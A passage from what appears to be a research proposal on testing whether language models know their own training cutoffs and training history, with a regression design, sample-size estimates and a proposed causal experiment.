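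The questions also need to be equally difficult, or dates will look easier just because they leave more evidence. The researcher could give a second model a sample of each variant's answers to other questions, including a news quiz, and ask it to identify the three facts. The researcher would then adjust the sample and the answer options until the second model was right about 70% of the time on each fact. This comparison also provides a check on introspection, because a variant that does no better than the second model gives no sign of special access to its own states.

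The analysis would then estimate

accuracy on other facts = a + b × accuracy on cutoff + c × general ability

where general ability is a score on ordinary benchmarks. If b is clearly above zero, variants that know their cutoffs better also know more about the rest of their training than their general ability would predict. About 30 variants would give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 at the usual 5% significance level. A correlation of 0.3 would take about 85.

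A further experiment could test whether one skill causes the other. The researcher would train half the variants to judge which months they remember well, without telling them their cutoffs, and see whether those variants also got better at identifying the rewarded habit and the order of their training. Results from Thompson and colleagues and from Yax and colleagues suggest that the gain would be small.

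A small OLMo model might score 25% on everything, which would show only that it was too weak for the test. The researcher should therefore use the largest model they can afford to retrain. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could run a version of the test on their frontier models without training new ones, because they already keep the records and probably have many internal variants with different training histories.
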